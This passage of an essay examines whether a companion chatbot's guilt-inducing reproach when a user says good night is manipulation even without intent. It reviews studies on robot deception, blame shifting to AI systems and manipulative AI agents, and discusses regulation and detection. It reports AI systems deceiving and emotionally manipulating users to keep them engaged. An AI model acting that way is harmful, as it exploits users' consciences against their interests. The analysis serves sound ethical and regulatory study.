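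Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested a case closer to the chatbot's hurt feelings. In their story, a robot helps a shop worker carry a couch and says it will be sore the next day, although it cannot feel anything. Of the 166 people who read it, 92 called the robot's behaviour deceptive, 36 said it was not, and 38 were unsure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average approval was −39.

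Other participants read about a robot carer that tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. They rated this about equally deceptive, but their average approval was 23. People can evidently call a machine's behaviour deceptive without condemning it. "Manipulative" may be harder to separate from disapproval, but the experiment did not test this.

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues asked 164 people in Britain about 42 techniques for influencing someone in conversation. The participants tended to see manipulative and coercive techniques as harmful and overt, and persuasive techniques as less harmful and more covert. This counts against the view that ordinary people take manipulation to mean hidden influence, although individual ratings varied widely and the survey did not cover manipulation by machines.

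None of these studies changed only the reason for a manipulative reply while keeping its words the same. A simple experiment could do this with the goodnight case. Everyone would read the same conversation, with one of the four explanations of where the reproach came from, and say whether the chatbot manipulated the woman. If people answered alike for versions A and B, the ordinary concept of manipulation would probably not require anyone to intend the guilt. Researchers would also have to ask whether participants thought the chatbot itself had intended the guilt, since Kneer's participants might well have thought so.

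A regulator could use such an experiment to predict how the public will understand a finding of manipulation, and a philosopher could use it to check whether a definition departs from ordinary usage. It could not show whether a chatbot has intentions, since most people could be wrong about that. Nor could it show that we should keep the ordinary concept. Kneer thinks philosophical accounts that set a high bar for intention matter little in practice, because ordinary psychology determines how people judge robots. That is a good reason to consult ordinary psychology when predicting people's verdicts, but those verdicts may still be unfair.

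### Being used and being worked on

An intent-free definition counts both version A and version B as manipulation, although the woman's complaint is different in each. In version A, somebody decided to exploit her good nature. If she found out who wrote the instruction, she could ask how they could do that to people, and expect an apology. In version B, nobody chose to make her feel guilty, so nobody can apologise for that choice. She can still ask why nobody checked what the training had produced, and demand that the company remove the reproach.

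"Manipulation" could cover both intended and unintended cases, just as "killing" covers both murder and a death caused by a careless driver. Defenders of intent can object that only version A involves being used by someone, and that using one word for both cases hides this difference. But we could specify intended or unintended manipulation when the difference matters, much as lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact.

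The qualifying word may well be lost in a headline. But reserving "manipulation" for version A also has a drawback, because version B would then be classed as a design flaw, like a sticking button, even though exploiting customers' consciences is not what keeps a sticking button in a product. In both versions, the woman reads the reproach because guilt tends to keep people talking, and this similarity seems important enough to justify a shared word.

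### Whether the company escapes blame

If the algorithm is the manipulator, the company might look like a bystander. The precautions that Cardiff University's post asks companies to take are a reasonable answer, since a dog's owner who leaves the gate open is still at fault when the dog bites someone. But they concern who should take responsibility, and in practice people may still blame the company less.

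*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) investigated whether this happens when people see a mind in an AI system. In the first study, 180 participants divided responsibility for incidents such as an unfair distribution of vaccines. On average, they gave the AI system about 8%, its programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. Those who saw more of a mind in the system tended to give it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

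Joo then told participants about an AI system that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Joo called it simply an AI or an algorithm for some participants, and for others described it as Tony, a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions. Participants assigned 10% of the responsibility to Tony and 23% to the company, compared with 6% and 29% when the system had no name.

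The evidence that the company benefited is weak. The experiment had only 101 participants, and the company's share was significantly lower only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), which looks for a difference in one direction. The shares also had to add up to 100%, so any increase in the AI system's share had to reduce someone else's. When participants in a separate experiment rated each party's fault on its own scale, giving the AI system a personality increased its blame but did not reduce the company's.

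Joo varied how much of a mind the system seemed to have, not whether anyone called it manipulative, so the results are more worrying for people who attribute intentions to a chatbot than for those who use an intent-free definition. Still, Rosero and colleagues' results suggest that people can overlook the humans behind a machine even when a story mentions them. About three-quarters of those who read about the couch named no deceiver besides the robot, and only one person named the researchers who had put it in the shop.

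In a third story, a robot cleaner secretly filmed a guest in a holiday home. This time 111 of 161 participants named the property's owner or manager as a deceiver, perhaps because they could easily see why an owner would want the film. It is less obvious who gains when a robot claims to have a sore back, or when a companion chatbot claims to have hurt feelings. A regulator who calls such a chatbot manipulative should therefore also explain who profits when users stay longer.

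Kneer worries that people who use machines to deceive others may receive less blame than they deserve. A related laboratory study, *Hiding Behind Machines*, suggests that delegating to an algorithm may help people evade punishment. Participants could rely on either their own performance or an agent's in a task that affected another player's pay. The agent was another person in one condition and an algorithm in the other. However, in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, about 31% of participants attributed control over a chatbot's actions and outcomes to the humans behind it.

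### Stricter rules for machines

Tarsney's case for a stricter standard for AI-generated content rests partly on the reach of AI systems and the trust that people place in them. Tarsney also argues that competition between persuaders may fail to protect people. For example, a political party that gets a more capable model a few months before its rival could gain a significant advantage in an election. AI systems may also learn to mislead people very effectively without saying anything that breaks our ordinary rules of honesty.

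A stricter rule may be easier to enforce against machines than against people. Tarsney cites three reasons from Owain Evans and colleagues (2021): AI systems might meet higher standards more consistently than people, we may care less about protecting their right to lie, and monitoring them could cost less. We let a lawyer tell a jury that she is confident of her client's innocence when she isn't, and few people would want officials to investigate every such remark. A company can check its chatbot's replies automatically, although the logs also contain users' private messages.

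Evans and colleagues themselves propose a narrower standard, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements they should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Users could then guard against subtler tricks by asking the system, for example, whether an impartial auditor would find its last reply misleading. Tarsney objects that people often cannot question an advertisement or a political message, and that an unwary user may not think to ask. The woman in the goodnight case, for instance, would probably not respond to a reproach by asking whether an auditor would find it misleading.

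Tarsney's reasons justify stricter rules for some AI systems, but they don't require a new definition of "manipulation". American law sets a lower alcohol limit for drivers of commercial vehicles than for other drivers without redefining "drunk". A legislature could similarly restrict what chatbots may do to influence people without calling everything it forbids manipulation.

The reasons for a special standard for AI-generated content also apply more strongly in some cases than in others. Suppose a salesman reads out a pitch that a language model wrote for him. The standard might make the pitch unacceptable, although the same words would be acceptable if he had written them himself. Treating the two differently makes sense if ten thousand salesmen are using the model to tailor pitches to their customers. It is harder to justify if he is the only one, since his customer faces much the same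 influence whoever wrote the pitch.

### What each task needs

Blaming someone for manipulation requires knowing what that person intended, knew or ignored. The deployer in version A deserves a different kind of blame from a developer that failed to test for guilt trips, even if their users had the same experience. A finding of manipulation that doesn't depend on intent can establish that something went wrong, but the judge must then look for a person who chose it, noticed it or should have checked for it. Blaming the chatbot itself would also require more than showing that it had a bad effect.

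Companies have to know in advance what a ban forbids, and a regulator has to be able to prove a breach. Franklin and colleagues point out that including intent helps separate purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation. But proving intent may depend on internal messages that do not exist. The explanatory condition avoids that problem, but the regulator would need access to training records. It is probably better to ban particular practices with predictable effects, such as making users feel responsible for a chatbot's feelings when they try to leave, and to consider intent only when setting the fine.

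Testing before release calls for a broader definition, because a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken fine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test conversations contain a manipulative reply. A detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged conversations are manipulative. A safety team could still learn a lot by reading all 585, but a regulator who issued a fine for each would usually be wrong.

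Even in testing, a definition can be too broad. Klenk warns that if too many things count as manipulation, designers will face too many requirements and lose sight of the problem. A safety team can use a broad definition to choose which conversations to read and a narrower one to decide what to fix. Looking for signs of intention is still worthwhile because they may indicate what the system would do in situations that nobody tested.

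Users need a definition they can apply without seeing the company's records, and their impressions are not enough. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment with 233 participants in which most of those who dealt with manipulative AI agents found them helpful. In one comparison, only 13.2% of people who had talked to a manipulative agent reported signs that it was influencing them, compared with 28.9% of those whose agent also had a set of manipulative strategies.

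*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Almost everyone in the experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, with or without a label, so telling them its purpose was more useful than telling them it was a chatbot. However, only 79.1% of those who saw the disclosure correctly recalled it afterwards.

In version B, the developer has no plan to make people feel guilty, so it has none to disclose, but it could still tell users that it trained the chatbot to keep them talking. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective. That definition suits a tool that warns people about concealed aims, but users also need advice about guilt trips that they can see. A user can ask whether she would still want to stay if the chatbot had just said good night.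 She can close the app without knowing whether anyone meant her to feel guilty, though she may want to know before she renews her subscription.
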